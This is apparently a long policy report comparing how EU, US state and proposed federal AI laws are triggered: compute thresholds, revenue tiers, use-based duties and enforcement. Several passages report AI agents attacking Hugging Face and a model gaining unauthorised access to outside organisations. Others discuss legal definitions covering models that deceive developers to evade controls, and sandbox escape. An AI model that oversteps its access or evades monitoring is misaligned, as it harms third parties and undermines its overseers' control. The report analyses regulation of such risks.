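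Liability has limits as a way to prevent catastrophes. A victim has to trace the harm to the developer, which is difficult if the model's faults are hard to detect, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. The victim also needs a right to sue. TCJL, a Texas group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, notes that the first draft of HB 1709 included that right but the filed bill did not. Under the filed bill, a consumer could instead appeal to the company that made the decision and ask for an explanation.

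Lawmakers could also require companies that offer models to watch for misuse. In Ball's example, a developer might notice the same pattern in thousands of requests and stop the frauds together, whereas the police would see separate victims. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and checking whether the user has the verification needed for each. A verified virologist might then get an answer that an anonymous user would not. A duty to watch for misuse would apply to any company that offers a capable model, whatever its customers' purposes, so a law that included it would regulate more than uses. Ball adds that monitoring is often infeasible once a developer has published a model's weights.

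The remaining reply is to protect the likely targets. In another 2026 essay, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting models gains at most a few months, because open-weight models soon catch up. They would rather help hospitals, schools and power grids find their own weaknesses, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whether or not an attacker used AI. They point out that freely available programs have outperformed people at finding software flaws for years, yet these programs became important tools for defenders.

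This precedent is encouraging, but defenders took time to catch up, and early internet attacks did serious damage. In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also say that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at cybersecurity, and that agents might soon give attackers the advantage. Defence also requires money and cooperation from many public bodies and businesses, which they think is one reason governments find it easier to restrict a few AI companies. Meanwhile, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can protect itself against the risks of doing so.

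## How does the EU combine rules on uses with rules on models?

The EU's AI Act regulates both AI uses and AI models. A bank that uses AI to rank job applicants has duties because of that use, while the developer of the underlying model has separate duties because the model is general-purpose. Since July 2026, the rules on uses and the rules on models have also had very different timetables.

### Rules that follow the purpose

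The first half keeps the structure of the Commission's 2021 draft, with its banned practices, high-risk uses and transparency duties. The bans cover, for example, using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways. The transparency duties require chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content to carry marks that software can detect.

A system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and lifts. AI that serves as a safety component in one of these products is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

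General-purpose tools are hard to fit into this scheme. *Lineage Entries*, a collection of notes on legal definitions of AI by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, repeats the example of a teacher who uses a chatbot to evaluate students. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, but it is unclear whether that would include the teacher or the school. Making the model's developer responsible instead would not solve the problem, because the developer cannot foresee every setting in which people will use the model.

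A rule about a use can also affect how a company designs its product. In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with the bans applying from 2 December. A user breaks them only by using a system to generate such content. But a company that offers a general image generator can also break them if such content is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards.

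### Rules that follow the model

ChatGPT appeared while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act. According to Lenhart and colleagues, the European Parliament wanted public disclosures about every foundation model, meaning a broadly trained model that can serve many purposes. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred a code of conduct because it feared that regulation would hold back new European companies. The Commission proposed heavier duties for more capable models, and the final law has two tiers.

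The lower tier covers all general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only a guide, and a model that just transcribes speech is too narrow to count as general-purpose, however much compute it took to train. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

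Developers of models in the upper tier, which covers systemic-risk models, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Lenhart and colleagues criticise the definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be "specific to" the abilities of the most capable models. Much older systems also cause discrimination, for instance, so it is unclear whether discrimination caused by a frontier model qualifies.

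### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The test begins with a relative standard. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, approves of this standard because it moves with the technology. But read strictly, it excludes a model slightly behind the leader. A model could also drop out of the class when better ones appear, even though it has become no less dangerous.

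The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended in July 2026, makes the standard easier to apply by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model can still qualify below that figure. For example, one that matched the leading models with as little compute as DeepSeek-V3 used might meet the capability test without the presumption. But its developer would have plenty of room to disagree, because the article refers to benchmarks without naming any.

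Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or it learns that the model will. Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier, plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP lasting about 16 weeks. At a steady pace, the model would pass 10^25 FLOP after 5% of the run, or less than six days. Since Alder knows its plans in advance, if it intends to sell the model in Europe, its two weeks would probably start before training does.

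Alder may include arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that these arguments must be about the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds them unconvincing, the model stays in the class. Alder could not make a good case if its model is at the frontier, but Meta could for Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold but far behind the best models of late 2026.

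The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption does not cover, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the more technical ones, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the types of input and output. Others concern what the model can do, which tools it can use and how many people use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can therefore use several of the triggers that other proposals offer as alternatives to compute, although it has to decide case by case. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

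Finally, the Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six. A delay of three to six months is tolerable, and far shorter than the three years it took to pass the Act.

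The Commission has used little of this machinery in public:

| Step | What the law provides | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | Applies above 10^25 FLOP | In force, with the original figure |
| Notification | Developer notifies within two weeks | Probably in use, but no published list of models found |
| Rebuttal | Developer argues that the model poses no systemic risk | No known case |
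| Designation | Commission adds a model under Annex XIII | No known case |
| New threshold | Commission adopts a delegated act | Not used |

The missing list matters because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish one. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the class misses efficient models or whether any developer has persuaded the Commission to exclude its model. The Commission has at least prepared to change how it classifies models. Its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), coordinated six studies on the subject, and the Commission has raised the possibility of adding other thresholds alongside compute.

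### Company duties with a model trigger

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's short list of duties into detailed commitments. Its safety and security chapter applies to a company only if it develops a systemic-risk model, but many of the commitments concern how the company is run.

A developer that signs the code must write a safety and security framework explaining how it will assess and manage systemic risks. It must also protect unreleased model weights, including from its own staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers another commitment, on who inside the company is responsible for these risks. The developer must assign four roles: overseeing the risks (for example, a board committee), managing them (heads of research or product), supporting and monitoring the people who manage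 them (a chief risk officer), and providing assurance that the arrangements work (an audit team). These people must have enough money, staff, information and computing power to do the job. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture.

Like California's SB 53, the Code imposes company-wide duties of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan want, but only on developers whose models trigger them. The Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market, and its recitals largely exclude models used only for a company's internal processes. Safe Superintelligence, which had no product on sale, could therefore spend $1 billion a year on research without taking on these duties.

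Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI were among the companies that signed the Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the voluntary Code. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies, and even a company that follows the Code gets no legal presumption of compliance. Maldonado notes that the Code narrows systemic risk to four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Commission's own description of systemic risks also includes threats to fundamental rights.

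### The first months of enforcement

The duties on model developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel in the meantime.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order a developer to reduce risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Anthropic, 3% of its 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. The Commission's harshest power is to withdraw a model from the market or recall it. A Commission spokesperson publicly mentioned that option on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and told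 developers to "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is small for the task. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported in 2026 that 40 people there worked on AI safety. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Anthropic alone had well over a hundred times as many employees as that unit.

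The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On security, it asked whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

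The question arose after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

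It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats that uncertainty as the first real test of the law. The Act excludes research and testing before a model is placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. However, that exception was written for planned trials, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face was unplanned.

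The company-level duties might let the Commission examine whether OpenAI's safety framework and security measures were adequate without having to prove that the Act covers the unreleased models, because OpenAI has other models on the European market and has signed the Code. That argument is untested, and OpenAI could reply that its commitments concern only the models it has released. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined any model developer or ordered one to withdraw a model.

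### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU technology law. The Parliament and the Council signed the AI part, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
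|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Bans on abusive sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |
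| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay will have effects after 2027, because the high-risk rules do not apply to systems already in use unless their design changes significantly. If the bank put its hiring tool into service in February 2027, it would have no high-risk duties that year, or in 2028 if it did not significantly change the design. A company selling such a tool could also keep selling it unchanged. The exemption may not last long for tools built on language models, since replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their systems change.

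AI models that were on the EU market before August 2025 must comply with the rules on models by 2 August 2027, whether or not their developers change them.

The Omnibus also made the choice of supervisor for some uses depend partly on the company, though the duties still depend on the use. If the same company, or companies in the same group, build both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, the AI Office usually supervises the system as well. A hiring assistant sold by Alder would normally fall under the AI Office, while the bank's own tool, built on the same model, would stay with a national authority. When the AI Office supervises such systems, it can inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties on a company that obstructs it.

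### Why one half started on time

According to the regulation, the delay happened because the technical standards that explain how to meet the high-risk requirements were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce those requirements. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also gives the need for standards as a reason for the postponement. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national contact point would handle AI supervision.

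But legislators did not delay the rules on models when guidance was late. The Code of Practice came out more than two months late, and the Commission issued its guidelines only 15 days before the duties began. Developers then had a year to adapt before the Commission could fine them. The EU could have taken a similar approach to high-risk uses, starting the duties on schedule and the fines later.

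Politics probably explains part of the difference. Lenhart and colleagues describe pressure on the Commission to simplify many of its technology laws. The Omnibus also eased some duties that had little to do with standards, such as the duty to train staff in AI. The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the new dates. The adopted text contains only the fixed dates, so companies will get the extra time even if the standards are ready early.

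The delay is therefore weak evidence against use-based regulation in general. The bans and most transparency duties also depend on how people use AI, but they rely much less on detailed engineering standards, and they started on time. A law that required frontier developers to meet equally detailed standards, checked by outside assessors, might well have been delayed as long.

Part of the difference comes from the approach. Rules on high-risk uses cover banks, schools, hospitals and device makers in 27 countries, so regulators have many more decisions to make about who is covered. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft on 30 July 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Omnibus also had to rewrite the definition of a safety component to make clear that features serving only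 convenience or efficiency do not count. The rules on systemic-risk models cover a few developers and have one main regulator, and most of those developers can tell from a single number whether they are covered.

The compute threshold needs updating more often than the list of uses, because it goes out of date as algorithms improve, while a category such as hiring stays the same. The Commission can amend both by delegated act, but it has left the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations since the Act entered into force in August 2024.

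## What do the US states' laws show?

The EU put its rules on AI uses and models into one act, while American states have mostly passed them separately. California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier models, with nearly identical definitions. Colorado passed a broad law on high-stakes uses in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

### Who has which duties under SB 53

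California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the law, a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP (a frontier model) is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer.

The table sorts the duties in the text that AGORA reproduces. The last column is about other general-purpose models that the same developer trained with less compute.

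| Duty | Who has it | Does it cover the developer's models below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | Large frontier developers | No |
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | All frontier developers | No |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Large frontier developers | No |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
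| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | All frontier developers | No, but the law encourages it |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without punishment | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Give those staff an anonymous channel inside the company | Large frontier developers | Yes |

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a report on the model, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. The fine is also small for large developers. Anthropic took in $1 million about every two hours in 2025, though a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

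A "critical safety incident" is defined narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026. Even if the model was above the compute threshold, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company, not if they had just got past weak barriers.

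### When the stronger model is below the threshold

Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier, trains its first model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then trains a second from scratch with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Thanks to better algorithms, the second model is stronger and much better at breaking into computer networks. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that something close to this has already happened.

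Alder is still a large frontier developer. The definition requires that a company "has trained" a frontier model and sets no end date, so the first model seems to be enough even if Alder stops offering it. Alder must therefore keep its framework up to date and follow it. It must also keep giving the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using the first model internally.

None of this has to cover the second model, because the framework requirement and the duties on release, internal use and incidents apply only to "frontier models". The requirement to describe how Alder protects unreleased weights also excludes it, because SB 53 defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model. Alder could use the second model internally for months and then release it without sending California anything about it. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk probably has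 the same limit, since the definition of catastrophic risk also requires a frontier model.

The whistleblower rules are different because they are in the state's Labor Code, which defines catastrophic risk to cover any foundation model. If one of Alder's safety researchers warns the attorney general that the second model could help someone build a biological weapon, Alder is not allowed to punish the researcher, though Alder itself has no duty to report the danger to the state.

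Alder's duties for the second model could also depend on how Alder makes it, even if either method would produce an equally capable model. If Alder continues training the first model, the definition counts the original training run too, so the second model is above the threshold however little compute Alder adds. If Alder instead distils the first model into a new one, the definition does not mention the compute used to train the original.

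Alder might include the second model in its framework anyway, since it would be awkward to explain why its best model was exempt. If Alder then broke its promises about that model, the attorney general could try to fine it for violating its own framework. Alder could reply that those promises are not legally part of the framework, because SB 53 defines a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risks and defines those risks as coming only from frontier models. A court would have to decide whether the promises count as part of the framework.

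The legislature could close most of this gap by using the whistleblower wording for the other duties, so that they covered every foundation model from a large frontier developer. Developers would then also have to report on many small and harmless models. A narrower version could cover any model that roughly matches the abilities of the developer's frontier models, but someone would have to test which models do.

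California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. Under SB 53, it must favour definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute and revenue fit these criteria better than tests of ability do, so the department may well propose changing the number rather than the measure. The legislature found that it may need new laws for dangerous models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier. Its findings do not mention a leading company whose best model took less compute.

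### How New York adopted California's wording

The New York legislature originally passed a stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, barred developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The March 2026 amendments, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article of state law that contained these rules. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

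| | New York, passed June 2025 | New York, amended March 2026 | Illinois, signed July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
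| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's original law would have covered Alder's second model if Alder had distilled it from the first. At the prices estimated earlier, 6 × 10^25 FLOP would cost between about $42 million and $96 million, well above the $5 million floor. Alder might have objected that its second model was better than the first, while the law defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent" abilities. If Alder had trained the second model from scratch, the original law would not have covered it either.

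The amendments also changed the test from a company's spending to its revenue. The original test was closer to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, although it counted only spending on compute to train frontier models. Safe Superintelligence, which had no product on sale in 2025, could have met the original test by training a large enough model. Under the amended law, such a company has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

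New York's original definition of a safety incident was also broader. It included a frontier model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of the developer's controls, provided the incident gave evidence of increased risk. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that its agents' attack on Hugging Face fell outside that definition.

New York's law has lighter duties than the legislature first wanted, but unlike California's, it creates a regulator that can add to them. This new office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules that require more reporting. Large frontier developers must file a statement of their main owners with the office and share the cost of running it.

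Illinois went further by requiring audits. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The two may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's rules on frameworks and reporting, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

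Illinois also changed some of California's wording, perhaps by accident. Its law defines a frontier developer, in the present tense, as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. If Alder never trained another model above the threshold, it could argue in Illinois that it was no longer a frontier developer. The whistleblower section uses a definition of catastrophic risk that requires a frontier model, so the researcher who warned about Alder's second model would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

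### Why the three laws converged

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. She complained in a memo that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The technology industry had pressed for changes, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger guardrails (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

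Illinois legislators modelled their bill on the other two states' laws to help create a national standard that Congress had not provided, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The companies had good reason to prefer familiar wording, since they already had to comply with California's law and could use one framework in all three states with few changes.

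With a shared standard, any mistake is also repeated in every state that adopts it. If 10^26 FLOP is the wrong threshold, three legislatures will each have to correct it. The states' rules also still differ on some points. A developer that operates in all three will in practice have to report incidents within 72 hours, even though California allows more time.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois requires developers to file statements about themselves from the same day, but it does not require safety frameworks until 2028. So only California has any experience of enforcement, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

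Outsiders cannot easily tell what SB 53 has changed. The state keeps incident reports and summaries on internal use confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services need not produce its first anonymised incident report until January 2027. The law also lets developers meet the release duty with a model card, which many were already publishing.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's SB 24-205 (2024) regulated AI systems that help make "consequential decisions", such as whom to hire. According to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers' central duty was to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination by an algorithm. A developer that followed the steps listed in the law was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Companies that used these systems also had to take reasonable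 care.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, as Workforce Bulletin reported. They postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 but could not agree on amendments. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

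The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the requirement for companies to assess a system's impact. The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, now mostly gives rights to the people affected. From 1 January 2027, the bank that ranks job applicants with a tool built on Alder's model must tell applicants in Colorado that it uses such a tool. If it rejects someone partly because of the ranking, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can then correct inaccurate personal data and, where "commercially reasonable", ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and may not simply defer to the software.

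But the bank no longer has to check in advance, as the old law would have required, whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. Existing law still forbids discrimination, and in a lawsuit the court would divide the fault between the bank and the tool's developer. The applicants would first have to suspect discrimination, though, and an explanation of one rejection may not reveal a pattern across thousands.

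The new law is also more precise than the Texas bill discussed earlier. It excludes advertising and tools that only draft or summarise text for human review, so an employer can advertise a job on social media without wondering whether the law applies. It expressly counts job applicants as consumers. Alder would probably have duties only if it had marketed or configured its model for such decisions.

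Enforcement looks modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's new duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the retreat to wider concern about overregulation. The Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws, and the EU had just agreed to delay its own rules. A bipartisan committee in Colorado recommended the changes. State senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

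### The duties mattered more than the triggers

The surviving laws on frontier developers demand much less of companies than Colorado's first law on AI uses, which made companies responsible for preventing a harm. The frontier laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report problems. According to the legislative findings in both California and New York, the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily. So although frontier laws spread to three states while Colorado's law failed, this doesn't show that laws on developers work better than laws on uses.

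Heavier duties in frontier bills did not take effect either. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and New York removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases before it took effect. Colorado still regulates AI by its use, but it narrowed the wording that determines which uses are covered and changed the duties. In both kinds of law, legislators kept rules about disclosure and dropped general duties to prevent harm.

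The trigger probably still had some effect, because it determines how many companies have a reason to object. Only a few American companies are at the frontier, and two of the largest supported the Illinois law. Colorado's first law would have applied to banks, insurers, landlords and employers across the state, most of which had no compliance staff for AI and little to gain from the law. Rules on frontier developers are therefore easier to pass and keep, but they aren't a substitute for rules on uses, which deal with different harms.

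The states have also produced less evidence than one would expect from the number of laws. New York and Illinois took most of their text from California, so the three laws amount to little more than one experiment, which has been running for less than a year. Neither version of Colorado's law had applied to any decision by early December 2026. Nobody can yet tell whether SB 53 has made frontier models safer, or whether Colorado's original law would have made hiring fairer.

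## What would trigger a US federal law?

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, although members of both parties had drafted several bills. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would apply when a company trains a model above a compute threshold, and the company's size would determine how much it must do. The proposals differ more over who could stop a dangerous model and whether states could keep their own rules than over what would trigger a law.

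### The proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan joined after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cybersecurity.

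IAPP's *A view from DC* observes that the draft's scope was close to that of the three state frontier laws. Its fines were much higher, at up to $1 million per violation per day. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models in the U.S. House of Representatives as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925.

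Stricter proposals came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the strongest of the three main current bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models improve or the inputs used to develop them. Those limits could include a cap on research compute like the one Larsen and Dean suggest.

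The other two bills are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report changes to the revised bill's sponsors and its treatment of state law, but they don't mention any change to its trigger.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, independent evaluators would periodically examine a developer and its models (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). If they found an imminent risk of catastrophe, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

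| Proposal | Trigger | Who bears the duty | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | A frontier model, with a scope close to the state laws | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers |
| FRONTIER Act, July | A model above 10^26 FLOP | Its developer, in three tiers | Reports on models and incidents; for larger developers, a safety framework and outside checks |
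| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | No reported change | Frontier developers | Independent evaluation; the government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | A frontier model; the sponsors' announcement gives no figure | Frontier developers | Government testing, binding safety standards, liability for what models do to third parties |
| MONITOR Act | An advanced model | Its developer | Approval before release |
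| Anthropic's draft | A model above 10^25 FLOP from a large developer | That developer | Periodic outside evaluation; a court can block a model |

### What company size decides

The FRONTIER Act as introduced has three tiers. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Losing control of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so the definition is broader than California's. Fines of up to $1 million a day apply in every tier, whereas California fines only large developers.

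A company becomes a "large frontier developer" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must then register with the Commerce Department, write a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and have an outside auditor check each year that it follows the framework.

The top tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period. These companies must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which judges at least every six months whether their safety measures are good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Both would be very difficult to estimate, but the question is more useful than whether a company has followed its own plan.

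Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier, has taken in $3 billion in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI development in each of the past three years. Its three-year revenue of $9 billion is high enough for the top tier, but its spending of $6 billion is too low. Alder therefore needs the yearly audit, but nobody outside the company has to judge whether its framework is adequate.

The spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, though its threshold for a large developer averages about $333 million a year, compared with their $1 billion. The bigger difference is that spending alone never brings a company under the bill. A company that spends billions without training a model above 10^26 FLOP has no duties, and one that trains such a model before it has much revenue stays in the lowest tier. Safe Superintelligence could be in either position.

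| Proposal | What company size decides | Does it cover internal use? | Does it cover models below 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Mostly how heavy the duties are | Probably, since the FRONTIER Act grew out of it | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act, July (no reported change to these points since) | Only how heavy the duties are | Yes | Only if they derive from a model under an emergency order |
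| SAFE AI Act | Not specified in the announcement | Yes, with tests before internal use | Not specified in the announcement |
| Anthropic's draft | Whether the law applies | Partly: the government could block use as well as release | Yes, down to 10^25 FLOP |

The FRONTIER Act's rules on internal use go beyond California's. A large developer must send the government a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, unless the government agrees to another schedule. The Secretary of Commerce could also order Alder to stop using a model internally, or to stop training it, if the use or training posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

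### A threshold that can only rise

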